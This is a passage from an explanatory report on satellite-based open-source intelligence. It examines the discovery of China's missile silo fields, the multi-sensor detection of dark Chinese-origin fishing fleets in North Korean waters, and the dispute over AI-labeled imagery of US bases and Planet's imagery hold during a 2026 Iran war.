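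Once a person had identified the domes as a clue, software could have done much of the searching. Researchers could have trained a network on the air domes that cover sports fields in many cities, without needing pictures of secret sites, and then used it to search the desert, where sports domes are rare. Simple change detection might also have worked, since each dome altered about 40 pixels in free images. It would also have flagged every new mine, greenhouse and solar farm, but a program could have kept only groups of similar objects spaced about 3 km apart.

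A network trained on the rectangular domes at Yumen and Hami might have missed the round ones at the third field, near Ordos, but a person who knows what the domes are for would have little trouble recognizing them in a different shape.

Searching for domes finds only silos that are under domes on the day of the image. Crews take a dome down after several months, and by November 2021 they had removed at least 29 domes at Yumen. Archived images partly solve this, since a researcher who learns of a clue late can still look for it in older images. But none of these searches would have found any other silos that China had built under sheds or nets. The Federation saw no other dome complexes of this size in China, but warned against confirmation bias, since there might be relevant sites that nobody had spotted.

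### Silos or wind turbines

The Chinese government did not confirm or deny that the sites were silos. The state-owned tabloid Global Times wrote that some people in China thought they might be the foundations of wind turbines, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. The idea had some basis, since wind farms are also built on regularly spaced sites in open country, and China builds many of them.

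The Federation checked a site in northern China that had a similar pattern in coarse images, though with much shorter gaps. Sharper images showed that the structures were for wind turbines and were much smaller than domes, so the two kinds of site look different at high resolution. The Federation also found some evidence of turbines going up among the suspected silos at Yumen. This doesn't weaken the case for silos, since some American silos also stand close to wind turbines.

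The three teams' similar findings were weaker evidence than they seem, because each team found a different field and all three relied on the same interpretation of the domes. If the domes at Jilantai had covered something other than missile silos, all three teams could have been wrong.

The argument therefore depended on interpreting Jilantai correctly, and the evidence there was good. Satellite images from August 2019, taken before a shed hid the work, showed a deep hole 6 m wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 m wide. Other images showed semicircular structures that looked like sections of a silo wall.

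The best test of whether the sites were silos came when crews removed the shelters, because researchers could then compare the ground at Yumen with the ground at Jilantai. By November 2021, more than 40 shelters had come down across the sites. Yumen had an apparent hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings beside it and an access road with wide turns for long trucks. These features closely matched those at Jilantai, and a wind turbine would not need a hatch. An earlier attempt to see through a dome with radar was much less useful, showing little more than the frame of the airlock and some activity in the middle, where the silo should be.

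Kristensen and Korda (2021) also cite three apparent confirmations by US officials. US Strategic Command nearly confirmed the Hami report within days. That is significant evidence, but the command published no images or counts of its own, and it had an interest in drawing attention to China's buildup while Washington was debating the cost of new American missiles. The Pentagon had been more specific about the earlier discovery at Jilantai. In its 2020 report to Congress, it credited Kristensen and added that the silos were too small for China's old liquid-fueled missile, the DF-5.

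Even without the official statements, the pictures from Yumen would be convincing, because they show the same places before, during and after the domes.

### How many silos hold missiles

A count of silos is not a count of missiles. In 2021 several analysts suspected a "shell game", in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target them all. Lewis worked through the numbers in Arms Control Wonk's *A Second Silo Field* (2021), for the roughly 226 silos known or expected at the time:

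1. One American warhead has a 66% chance of destroying a silo, assuming a typical hardness.
2. If the attacker fires two at each silo and their failures are independent, a silo survives with a probability of 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%.
3. If every silo holds a missile, about 26 missiles survive.
4. If only 22 silos hold missiles, two or three survive. With three warheads each, that leaves about eight warheads to fire back.

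The attacker uses 452 warheads in both cases. Lewis concluded that eight warheads would be enough to deter the United States, so mostly empty silos could make sense for China. Silos are also cheap. Lewis recalled estimates from the 1980s of a couple of million dollars each. The calculation assumes that warheads miss independently of each other. If a fault in the missile's guidance made both warheads miss the same silo, more silos would survive.

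Satellite images can't show how many of the silos hold missiles, because a closed lid looks the same over a missile as over an empty shaft. At Jilantai, a satellite photographed what appeared to be a missile-loading operation in the summer of 2021. To count missiles this way, researchers would have to catch every loading at every silo and be sure that each canister was full and had not been removed since. In its annual report on China, published in December 2025, the Pentagon said that more than 100 of the silos in the three fields probably held missiles. That would be about a third of them, well above the one in ten in Lewis's example, but outside researchers can't check the figure.

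The shell game works only if the other side knows about the silos, and some analysts suspected that China wanted these fields to be found, according to Good Authority. If so, finding them was an easier test of searching by eye than finding a base that a government is seriously trying to hide.

### Attempts to automate the search

On October 26, 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American nonprofit, held an event on the "Opportunities & Risks of AI-driven Satellite Computer Vision for Nuclear Weapons Monitoring". Sara Al-Sayed, one of its fellows, studies how combining machine learning with satellite data affects nuclear stability and the verification of arms control agreements, and how biased training data might distort the interpretation of satellite data. The organization's outline of her research, *Sara Al-Sayed*, sets out these questions and gives no error rates.

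Biased training data is also a concern in searches for silos. A network trained mostly on American silos would probably be most reliable in the United States, where silo locations are already public. If it found nothing in China, a government might be wrongly reassured. A false alarm could be just as harmful, if a network labeled a wind farm as a hundred new silos and people believed the result before anyone had bought a sharp image.

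*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, argues, however, that change detection and the tracking of objects such as vehicles and launchers are mature, and that the remaining problem is adoption. That may be true of objects with plenty of labeled examples. Stanford HAI, announcing its seminar on thermal images, likewise noted that software has long helped analysts detect ships and aircraft, but described AI as largely untapped for other kinds of analysis. Change detection could have flagged the sites of the domes, but a person would still have had to work out what the domes were.

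A more recent find at Jilantai shows how slowly people can notice something unfamiliar. In 2026 the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* described a previously unknown kind of fixed launcher that may hold several shorter-range missiles. Construction began in late 2022, according to MiGFlug's *Rectangle Silos Rise at China’s Jilantai Test Base*, so the public didn't learn of it for more than three years, even though specialists had been watching the site since 2019. Each of its sliding roofs measures about 20 m by 6.5 m, little more than the area of one Sentinel-2 pixel, and would have been hard to spot with Kristensen's method of looking for new structures in free images. An automatic comparison of sharper images might have helped, since it would have had to cover only a known area rather than the whole country.

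*Inspections Without Inspectors*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in November 2025, also bases its plan on known locations. It proposes an interim agreement that would keep the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but replace on-site inspections with remote sensing. The two countries would resume notifying each other about their forces, so software would mainly have to watch declared sites for changes.

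The most detailed published attempt to automate part of the search for new silo fields is older and uses no neural network. Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, measured the terrain at Yumen, Hami and Hanggin Banner and had mapping software look for similar land elsewhere in China. The land had to meet four conditions:

- The bedrock had to lie more than 25 m down, because the missile Faust expected, the DF-41, is 20 to 22 m long.
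- The average slope had to be less than 2 degrees. The steepest ground at the three fields was 1.48 degrees.
- The surface had to be bare ground or scrub.
- A railway had to run within 81 km, the largest distance at the three fields.

The software then picked eight areas, two each for fields of 40, 60, 80 and 100 silos. It chose those with the deepest bedrock, although nothing suggests that a builder who needs 25 m of depth would prefer 100 m. The bedrock map is also less precise than its 100 m squares suggest, because its makers predicted the depths from 6,382 observations, about one for every 1,500 square kilometers of China. An area the size of the Hami field could easily contain no observations.

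Faust reports no error rate and no held-out test. Like the Monterey center's terrain filter for North Korea, the railway rule is weak because its limit is based on very few known sites. A limit set from the two fields closest to a railway would have excluded the third, and a fourth field of the same kind would have about a one in four chance of being farther from a railway than all three. Faust acknowledges that the rule removed a large part of southwestern China that otherwise looked suitable. In July 2026, Korda still mentioned only the original three fields, so the eight candidates have not yet been properly tested.

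## Fishing fleets that broke sanctions on North Korea

In 2020, a team led by Global Fishing Watch, a Washington nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels by satellite, set out to show that fishing fleets were breaking international sanctions on North Korea. In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Science Advances, 2020), Park, Lee and colleagues estimated that more than 900 vessels from China fished in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018.

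The vessels were fishing for squid, but the rule they broke is part of the UN sanctions meant to cut off money for North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles.

The team started work in 2018. Squid catches in South Korea and Japan had fallen by about 80% since 2003, despite both countries' efforts to reduce fishing, and observers had seen large vessels heading from China toward North Korea. But Global Fishing Watch's map showed little industrial fishing there, according to the organization's *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea*. The team suspected that the vessels were "dark", meaning they did not broadcast their positions.

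### What the sanctions forbid

The UN Security Council banned North Korea's seafood exports in August 2017. That December, its *Resolution 2397 (2017)* clarified that the ban also bars North Korea from selling or transferring fishing rights, directly or indirectly.

The 2017 figure is harder to interpret than the 2018 one because the sanctions changed during the squid season, which usually runs from May to December. A vessel that fished only from May to July 2017 did so before there was a ban on seafood. One that fished in the peak months, September to November, did so before the Council had mentioned fishing rights explicitly, though the word "clarifies" implies that the ban had covered them all along.

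The clarification also concerns a sale. If a foreign captain fishes in North Korean waters without paying anyone, that is poaching, and North Korea hasn't sold anything. A lawyer might still argue that the captain is procuring North Korean seafood, which the sanctions also forbid. *No longer a secret* (Park, 2021) describes the resolutions as prohibiting fishing by foreign states in North Korean waters, which is simpler than what the Council wrote.

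### From images to a fleet

The team combined four kinds of satellite data (ordinary images, radar images, night-time images and ship-tracking signals) in five steps:

1. A neural network searched Planet's daily 3 m images for pair trawlers, two vessels that tow one large net between them. A 40 m vessel is about 13 pixels long in such an image, enough to recognize a ship but usually not to tell what it is doing. Two similar ships moving side by side are much more distinctive. These images alone would have missed vessels under cloud or outside the area that Planet photographed that day.
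2. Sharper images helped confirm what kind of vessel the network had found. Planet's *Study Utilizes Satellite Data to Expose Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters* names its SkySat satellites as the source. They cover too little area to have done the search.
3. The team compared the number and location of the trawlers with radar images, which show large metal vessels in any weather. Radar can easily miss small wooden boats, and it often can't tell a trawler from another ship of the same size.
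4. Night-time images revealed vessels that lure squid to the surface with bright lamps. Each pixel is about 750 m wide, so a boat 60 m long and 10 m wide fills only about a thousandth of it, but its lamps brighten the whole pixel. North Korean squid boats carry far fewer bulbs, which let the team separate them from the industrial vessels. This sensor would have missed trawlers that were not using bright lights.
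5. The team overlaid signals from the automatic identification system (AIS), with which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to avoid collisions. Only a fraction of the vessels used it, so AIS alone would have missed most of the fleet. But the signals led back to ports.

According to Global Fishing Watch's *Report Exposes Rampant Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters*, this was the first time anyone had publicly combined these technologies to reveal the activity and catch of entire fleets at this scale.

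### How far the sensors check each other

Comparing the results with radar helps because the two sensors tend to fail for different reasons. Cloud edges and breaking waves can cause a network to make errors on ordinary images, while rough seas can cause errors in radar. If each sensor wrongly reports a vessel at a given spot 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong there only 0.25% of the time. The teams that found China's silo fields had no such check because they all relied on the domes.

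However, a trawler towing its net at 3 knots covers about 22 km in four hours, so unless two satellites pass at nearly the same time, researchers can compare totals and fishing grounds but can't easily match individual vessels. Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020) reports that on May 28, 2020, the team detected more than 600 pair trawlers by radar and fewer in ordinary images, which did not cover the whole area. A stricter test would compare the two counts only in the area that both satellites covered.

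Cross-checking also can't correct a mistake that both sensors share. Neither sensor shows who owns a ship or whether its captain has a permit, and researchers can't reliably use either one to determine whether trawlers seen on different days are the same ship.

Global Fishing Watch's summaries of the study don't include the network's precision or recall. Those figures matter less here than in a search for missile sites, because the finding doesn't depend on any single detection. If one in ten of those 600 trawlers were a false alarm, the remaining 540 would still support the same conclusion. The Missouri team was looking for only 16 sites, so 60 false reports would have made its final list useless.

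### Counting the vessels

The team's figures are minimums. Adding up each day's detections would count the same trawler dozens of times, while taking the busiest day would miss any vessel that was elsewhere that day. The satellites also don't provide a full set of images every day. For its 2020 update, the team used radar and ordinary images from 40 days, about a sixth of the season.

Global Fishing Watch estimated that at least 790 vessels spent a combined total of about 82,000 days in North Korean waters in 2019. That is an average of about 104 days per vessel, or about 335 vessels on an average day of the season.

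The team estimated the catch from the number of vessels at work over time and a typical catch rate for each type of vessel. They estimated that the fleet caught more than 160,000 metric tons of squid, worth over $440 million, in 2017 and 2018 combined. That is about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. The catch estimate is less certain than the vessel count because satellite images don't show how much each vessel caught.

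The South Korean coast guard also counted vessels from China as they crossed South Korean waters on their way north. These counts are a useful check because they came from people at sea rather than from satellites. But the team also used them to estimate fishing days, so the counts can't independently confirm that estimate.

Other counts differ widely. The UN panel of experts, which investigated sanctions violations for the Security Council, at first reported only about 200 Chinese vessels. That number was expected to come from fishermen whom officials had questioned, according to a Kyodo report quoted in North Korean Economy Watch's *UN panel says North Korea is selling fishing rights*. A fisherman may not know about vessels outside his own group. The panel's 2022 report included much higher counts from an unnamed member state.

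| Year | Global Fishing Watch, vessels from China | UN member state, foreign vessels entering |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | more than 900 | 1,711 |
| 2018 | more than 700 | 2,611 |
| 2019 | at least 790 | 1,882 |
| 2020 | about 700 | 2,389 |
| 2021 | no figure | 554 |

From 2017 to 2018, the satellite estimate fell by about a fifth, while the member state's count rose by half. The panel doesn't explain how the state counted. If the state recorded every crossing, a vessel that went home to unload and came back would count twice. The satellite method may also have missed vessels that neither trawled in pairs nor used bright lamps.

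According to another UN report from 2020, a member state had seen only about 70 boats heading for North Korean waters by the end of May that year, but the radar images already showed more than 600 trawlers by then. It is safe to say that hundreds of vessels fished there each year from 2017 to 2020, but it is unclear whether the true number was closer to 900 or 2,000.

### Presence, origin and violation

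The satellite images are strong evidence that the vessels were in North Korean waters. They show the vessels' positions, and two ships towing a net are fishing, not passing through. Neighboring countries dispute some of the boundaries in this sea, and the study used the zone that North Korea claims. A different boundary might change whether a few vessels near the edge count as inside the zone, but the fleet operated throughout North Korean waters.

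A missing tracking signal is weak evidence that a vessel broke sanctions. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a later worldwide study that used deep learning on radar images, found that about three quarters of industrial fishing did not appear in public tracking systems. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* also cautions that a missing signal doesn't necessarily mean illegal fishing.

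To show that the vessels came from China, the team needed to connect them to ports. Ships that broadcast their positions had come from Chinese ports and had also fished in Chinese waters, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Report exposes rampant illegal fishing in North Korean waters*. The team then had to assume that the silent ships resembled those that broadcast. If a random sample of 50 vessels had all come from China, for example, one could be 95% confident that at least 94% of the fleet was Chinese. But captains who leave their transmitters on are not a random sample, so the coast guard's observations and photographs are important additional evidence.

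A vessel that sails from a Chinese port doesn't necessarily have China's approval. The team assumed that Chinese interests owned and operated the vessels, but thought many were probably "three-no boats", which have no registration, flag or license. The study's usual term, "vessels of Chinese origin", fits the evidence better than "China's fleet".

The third claim, that the vessels' presence broke the sanctions, needs evidence that North Korea sold or transferred the right to fish. No satellite image can show that. The best evidence came from people who got close to the vessels or followed the business side:

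- Two member states gave the panel photographs and other information about Chinese vessels in mid-2019. Some displayed North Korean permit plates, and others carried North Korean documents, according to the UN panel's report of March 2020.
- A crew member said in an interview that a three-month permit cost about 400,000 yuan, or $57,594.
- The panel confirmed the contents of an online advertisement from March 2020 that included a model contract for fishing in North Korean waters. Under the contract, the foreign partner was to supply 100 fishing vessels.

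One member state estimated that North Korea earned $120 million from fishing rights in 2018. At the reported permit price, 700 vessels with two permits each would have paid about $81 million, and 2,611 vessels with one permit each about $150 million. The estimate is plausible because it falls between these totals, but it doesn't show which vessel count is right. The permit price comes from one crew member, and the member state may have calculated the revenue from its own vessel count.

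This evidence shows that North Korea was selling permits, but not that every vessel had one. More than 15 vessels that officials inspected in 2018 reportedly carried North Korean licenses. Those vessels were about 2% of the fleet estimated from satellite images. Some of the others may have been poaching. In 2020 a source told Daily NK that Chinese boats were escaping back to Chinese waters before North Korean military ships could reach them.

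It is clearer that the fishing was illegal than that every trip violated sanctions. A captain with a North Korean permit took part in a sale that sanctions banned, while a captain without one was poaching. China had also prohibited its vessels from fishing there. In 2020, Global Fishing Watch said that the vessels had "likely violated" the sanctions. Its later summary omits "likely" but includes no evidence that all the vessels had permits.

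### China's answers and the decline after 2020

China denied the earlier allegations by UN member states, calling some "baseless" and asking for more evidence. It told the panel that some of the reported ships had operated only in Chinese coastal waters and that others were not in its fishing register. Some had incomplete numbers, and China said that ships doing prohibited work use false identities, so it was very difficult to verify the panel's information.

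A count of 900 anonymous vessels can show that a ban is failing, but a port official needs to know which ship to detain. The panel said crews had painted over ships' names and replaced them. Satellite images could have helped direct patrols to the fishing grounds, where officers could photograph the plates and question the crews.

After the study appeared, China's foreign ministry said that the country had consistently enforced the Security Council's resolutions. In *Chinese Fishing Near North Korea Is a Symptom of a Bigger Problem*, analysts writing for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, took the findings as evidence of a wider problem and called the scale and persistence of the trade alarming. China and South Korea agreed to step up joint efforts against illegal fishing in North Korean waters, according to Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*.

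That analysis reports about 50% fewer vessels from September to November 2020 than in the same months of earlier years. Global Fishing Watch attributes the decline to the pandemic and increased satellite monitoring. The 50% decline applied to the second half of the season, and the total for 2020, about 700 vessels, was only about 11% below 2019. Global Fishing Watch's later summary makes the decline sound larger by saying that it saw about half as many vessels in the year after publication.

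The drop followed the study's publication in July, so publicity may have helped, but the pandemic is at least as good an explanation. North Korean boats in Russian waters, which the team also tracked, fished nearly 95% fewer days in 2020, and media reported that North Korea had forbidden its fishers to go far offshore. Some of the Chinese vessels may also have moved, since Japanese authorities saw many more of them crossing into adjacent waters that year.

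In the member state's figures, the big drop came a year later, from 2,389 vessels in 2020 to 554 in 2021. The same state said that the area open to foreign vessels had shrunk in 2021, which suggests that North Korea's own decisions had a large effect, regardless of what the satellite images had shown. China told the panel that its authorities had tightened management of fishing companies. But according to a member state, North Korea was still selling or transferring fishing rights in 2021, and the panel was continuing to investigate.

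The panel no longer exists. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and it stopped work at the end of April.

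## AI-labeled images of US bases and the limits on imagery during the 2026 Iran war

In 2026, US officials alleged that AI-labeled satellite images published by MizarVision, a Chinese company, were helping Iran aim missiles and drones at American bases. The war had begun on February 28 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Five weeks later, Planet, whose images had helped researchers find the silo field at Yumen, stopped releasing new images of the region at the US government's request.

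### What MizarVision published

MizarVision is a private company in Hangzhou, founded in 2021, with fewer than 200 employees. It posts satellite pictures on Chinese social media that label types of aircraft, ships, radars and air-defense systems, and says it uses AI to find these objects.

Its first large batch on the American buildup came out on February 20, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. On February 24 the company showed where Patriot air-defense systems stood at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. On February 27 it showed dozens of aircraft at the same base and about 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel. Less than 48 hours later, Iran attacked Prince Sultan and seriously wounded an American service member, who died in hospital. The company's posts were public, so their dates are well documented. In *US Intelligence Says Chinese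 Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, written for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), Zwartz and Calderwood (2026) count at least half a dozen posts on Prince Sultan in the week before the war.

The company also posted pictures of an Iranian drone carrier and of a chip factory that Taiwan's TSMC was building.

The source of the pictures is much less clear, because MizarVision doesn't disclose it. Some appear to come from the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar) and from Airbus, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). Vantor told the Post that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said that MizarVision was not a client and that it had checked MizarVision's wartime posts and found no Planet images. Neither statement about clients rules out resale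 by a third party.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes MizarVision buys many images from the operator of Jilin-1, a Chinese fleet of more than 100 satellites. On March 13 MizarVision boasted that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base "for the first time". It may have meant the picture from February 27. If it meant a newer one, the February picture presumably came from a foreign satellite.

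MizarVision has weak links to the Chinese state. Business listings show that the government owns 5.5% of the company, a stake that Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute calls small by Chinese standards. The company also holds a certificate that the Chinese military requires of its suppliers, which allows it to sell to the military but does not mean that the military ordered the posts. Michael Dahm, a specialist in Chinese aerospace, found it suspicious that a business would give such images away for so long, and suspected that somebody else was paying. A more ordinary explanation is advertising, since MizarVision's website cites its tracking of US forces as proof of what its product can do.

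### How good the labels are

Only one outside check of the labels seems to be public. Aris (2026) reported in *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* that the trade publication Aviation Week had confirmed that an annotated picture of Prince Sultan showed more than a dozen US planes. MizarVision has published no precision or recall figures, and a few correct posts can't replace them, because the company chooses what to post. It also hasn't explained how much of the labeling its staff did or corrected by hand.

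The task was also easy. An F-22 is about 19 m long, or 38 pixels in a 50 cm image, and the jets were parked on open concrete at a well-known air base. A person could count 11 of them in a minute. The Missouri team's search for 16 sites along a stretch of coast was much harder. AI could still add volume at known bases by letting a small company go through dozens of them every day.

MizarVision also makes bigger claims, including that it followed American missiles in the Pacific "in real time" and tracked the US buildup around Venezuela months before the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has publicly tested these claims. Analysts told the Post that the operation seems to have caught Beijing off guard, which would be surprising if Chinese companies could see as much as they advertise.

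### Whether the images helped Iran choose targets

On April 5, Zwartz and Calderwood reported that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's images to help pick targets. Their source worked in the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and a second US government source confirmed the classified assessment existed. The DIA source said the Guard was monitoring the posts and that specific equipment "clearly became targets" after the company labeled it.

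This allegation comes from anonymous officials, and the DIA has published no evidence for it. A day earlier, the Post had reported that US officials and experts disagreed about whether adversaries were using such tools.

China's foreign ministry told the ABC that the images were understood to come from open sources and that publishing them was routine market practice. It accused "certain entities" of maliciously linking China to the war. MizarVision did not respond to the ABC or the Post.

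The timing of the posts is weak evidence that they helped the attackers. Prince Sultan was an obvious target, and any attacker would make aircraft and air defenses a high priority, with or without labels. The year before, a news site had published the Monterey center's analysis of the radars at Natanz about a month before Israel attacked, but that sequence doesn't show that Israel needed the article.

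Iran also had other sources:

- The Revolutionary Guard had bought a Chinese-built spy satellite, TEE-01B, in 2024 and used it to watch US bases before and after strikes, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Washington Examiner's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases in Middle East* (2026).
- Russia gave Iran targeting information, the Post reported.
- Public online maps show sensitive details of the bases Iran attacked, as Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, found for the investigative group Bellingcat.

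Comparing Iran's strikes on labeled and unlabeled targets could help separate these explanations. If Iran hit a much larger share of the Patriot launchers that MizarVision had labeled than of similar launchers it had not labeled, that would be some evidence that the labels mattered. The Pentagon has the records for such a comparison but has not released one.

On May 8 the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026), The Earth Eye "provided satellite imagery to Iran", and Chang Guang, which operates Jilin-1, collected images of US facilities to support Iranian requests. The department classed all three companies' actions as assistance to Iran's military, but it said only that MizarVision "published open-source images" of US military activity.

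The strongest allegation came later and was not made against MizarVision by name. On July 17 an Iranian missile attack killed three US troops at a base in Jordan. Bergengruen, Holliday and Seth (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *U.S. Links Chinese Satellite Imagery to Iranian Strike That Killed Three Troops* that Iran had acquired sharp images of the base from Chinese entities before and after the attack. The officials they cited called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support had lethal consequences. They declined to identify the suppliers and did not allege that Beijing was directly involved. Chinese officials asked for proof.

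### How Planet closed its archive

Planet normally gives customers its sharp images within hours. It restricted them in three steps:

| Announced | Area | Restriction on new images |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones, but not Iran | 4-day delay |
| March 10 | the same area, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | 14-day delay |
| April 4 | Iran and the wider conflict region | withheld indefinitely, back to March 9 |

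Only the last restriction is documented as a US government request. Planet did not say whether Washington had asked for the first delay, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The company attributed the second delay to talks with experts inside and outside government. In April it told customers that the government had asked all satellite image providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region. Planet would still release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The hold went back to March 9, so it also covered images that were already due for release under the two-week delay.

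Vantor limited access too, but said it was following its own long-standing policy and had received no explicit request.

US law gives the government a stronger tool, known as shutter control. Every American satellite operator needs a license, which lets the government order the operator to withhold images for national security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the fullest account of the restrictions, notes that the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite with sharp enough images. Since 2020, limits imposed through shutter control have had to cover the smallest area and shortest time necessary. The request during the Iran war was voluntary, so the government did not have to settle whether limits covering several countries for three months would pass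 that test.

Planet reopened the archive at the start of July. The release included about 250,000 images taken since March 9, which show damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to a Russian-language news report of July 4, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026).

In November, news outlets again reported that Planet was limiting images at the US government's request. According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), the restrictions by then covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

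### What outside researchers could not see

On October 14 Sam Lair and three other analysts published a study of the kind that the hold had prevented, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026). It covers three large missile plants, at Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud. The analysts saw signs of activity underground, but only limited progress in clearing debris and rebuilding on the surface. Their findings broadly agreed with a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had resumed assembling missiles in tunnels, probably from parts in stock.

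From April to July, an outside researcher who relied on Planet could not have checked such a report. The public would have had to take the word of governments fighting the war on whether Iran was rebuilding and how quickly.

The study also shows that much of the loss was temporary. Planet's satellites kept photographing the region, so analysts could date the work at a plant once the archive reopened. The recovery is probably less complete for the sharpest images, because a researcher who can't receive an image has little reason to order one. The three plants were also easy cases, since the analysts chose them for their size and visible buildings. US and Israeli strikes hit many other factories that make missile components, and surveying those would require more sharp images.

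The hold also made reporters depend on Iran, whose government had released satellite pictures of more than 100 successful strikes on bases and other facilities. Washington Post reporters checked these against older Planet images and free European ones and found no evidence that any were fake. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures were missing from Iran's pictures, but the reporters found them in older Planet images.

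The method works well for confirming damage but poorly for judging how accurate the attacks were, because Iran chose the pictures. They might show a near miss beside a damaged building, but they would not include a missile that landed in empty desert. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures, told the Post that the strikes were precise and that there were "no random craters indicating misses", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Iran's selection could also explain the absence of such craters.

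Bellingcat used free European radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf, and some newsrooms bought single images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Free images can often show that something changed, but at 10 m per pixel, an F-22 is only two pixels long. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who monitors conflicts from space, faces the same problem in Gaza, where a damage-mapping tool built in 2023 combines free European images with higher-resolution American ones. Without the American images, researchers can't easily tell what kind of building was destroyed or what weapon was used.

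### One detector for verification and targeting

A detector that counts missile launchers for an arms control agreement records what it found, where and when, which is also what an attacker wants to know. MizarVision describes its mission much as open-source researchers might, as making intelligence from satellite images available to more than a few organizations. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commercial images of its forces at the border appeared widely in the news, and Dahm says the US government itself later passed many such images to the Ukrainian military in real time.

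Targeting can tolerate more errors than verification can. If a detector labels ten aircraft and two of them are decoys, an attacker who fires at all ten wastes two missiles but may find that acceptable. A monitoring group that accuses a country of having ten aircraft when it has eight has made a false accusation. A detector can therefore be too unreliable for verification but good enough for targeting, so a high error rate does not prevent misuse.

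They also differ in how fresh the images must be, which is the best argument for a delay. An aircraft can leave in minutes and a Patriot launcher in hours, so a two-week-old picture is little help in hitting either. But a missile plant or a silo field takes months to build. Construction at Yumen had gone unnoticed for more than a year, so two more weeks would hardly have mattered there.

Lair, who thinks adversaries should not get commercial images for targeting, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay solves that problem and that the case for an indefinite hold was weak. This is mostly right, but a delay doesn't protect buildings, fuel tanks and fixed radars, which are still there two weeks later. A delayed image can also show an attacker which of them survived a strike and need to be hit again. Iran's purchase of images after the July strike suggests that it wanted to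 know what had survived.

Delays in releasing images make it harder to investigate individual attacks. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. Journalists used satellite images to show that the United States was probably responsible, while the Pentagon was still disputing it. Planet's first delay began six days later. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, argues that outside checking is most valuable in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, and even the four-day delay is longer than that.

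### Who can cut off the images

Washington did not need to give an order because, as Ballinger says in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), it is the companies' biggest customer. Defense and intelligence is also Planet's fastest-growing business, up more than 50% last year. So the government can, with just a request, cut off the main source of images for outside researchers who might want to check on it.

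The government had a serious reason to seek limits on imagery. An Iranian drone killed six American service members in Kuwait at the start of the war, and Planet can't control where an image goes after selling it. As of May there was no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any US satellite company, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But if MizarVision used Vantor's images and Iran used MizarVision's posts, Iran was using American pictures indirectly. Iran's own satellite can't be everywhere, and daily images from more than 200 others would have filled many of the gaps in its coverage.

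Critics suspect a motive other than troop safety. Lair guessed that the hold had more to do with embarrassment over what open-source researchers had revealed, and Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, said the administration was restricting the public's view. Nobody has produced a document that shows such a motive. But troop safety is a poor explanation for limits on images of places without US troops, and the images repeatedly contradicted the official account of the damage.

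The hold also could not stop Iran from buying images elsewhere. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily supply images of the same areas. If US officials are right about the July attack, that is what happened. The indefinite hold may have made Iran's targeting somewhat harder, but it hurt journalists and researchers most, because they had fewer alternatives than a government at war. A two-week delay with quick exceptions for possible attacks on civilians would have kept much of the protection while restricting journalists and researchers far less.

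Researchers can spread the risk by buying from companies in several countries, though any of those governments might make a similar request. Ukraine announced in 2024 that it had agreed with satellite companies to limit images of its own territory. Free public images are harder to cut off for a single customer, but they depend on public funding, and the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission. Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. It still needs funding, a way to prevent misuse of the images, and a country outside US control to operate from.

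## How findings are checked before publication

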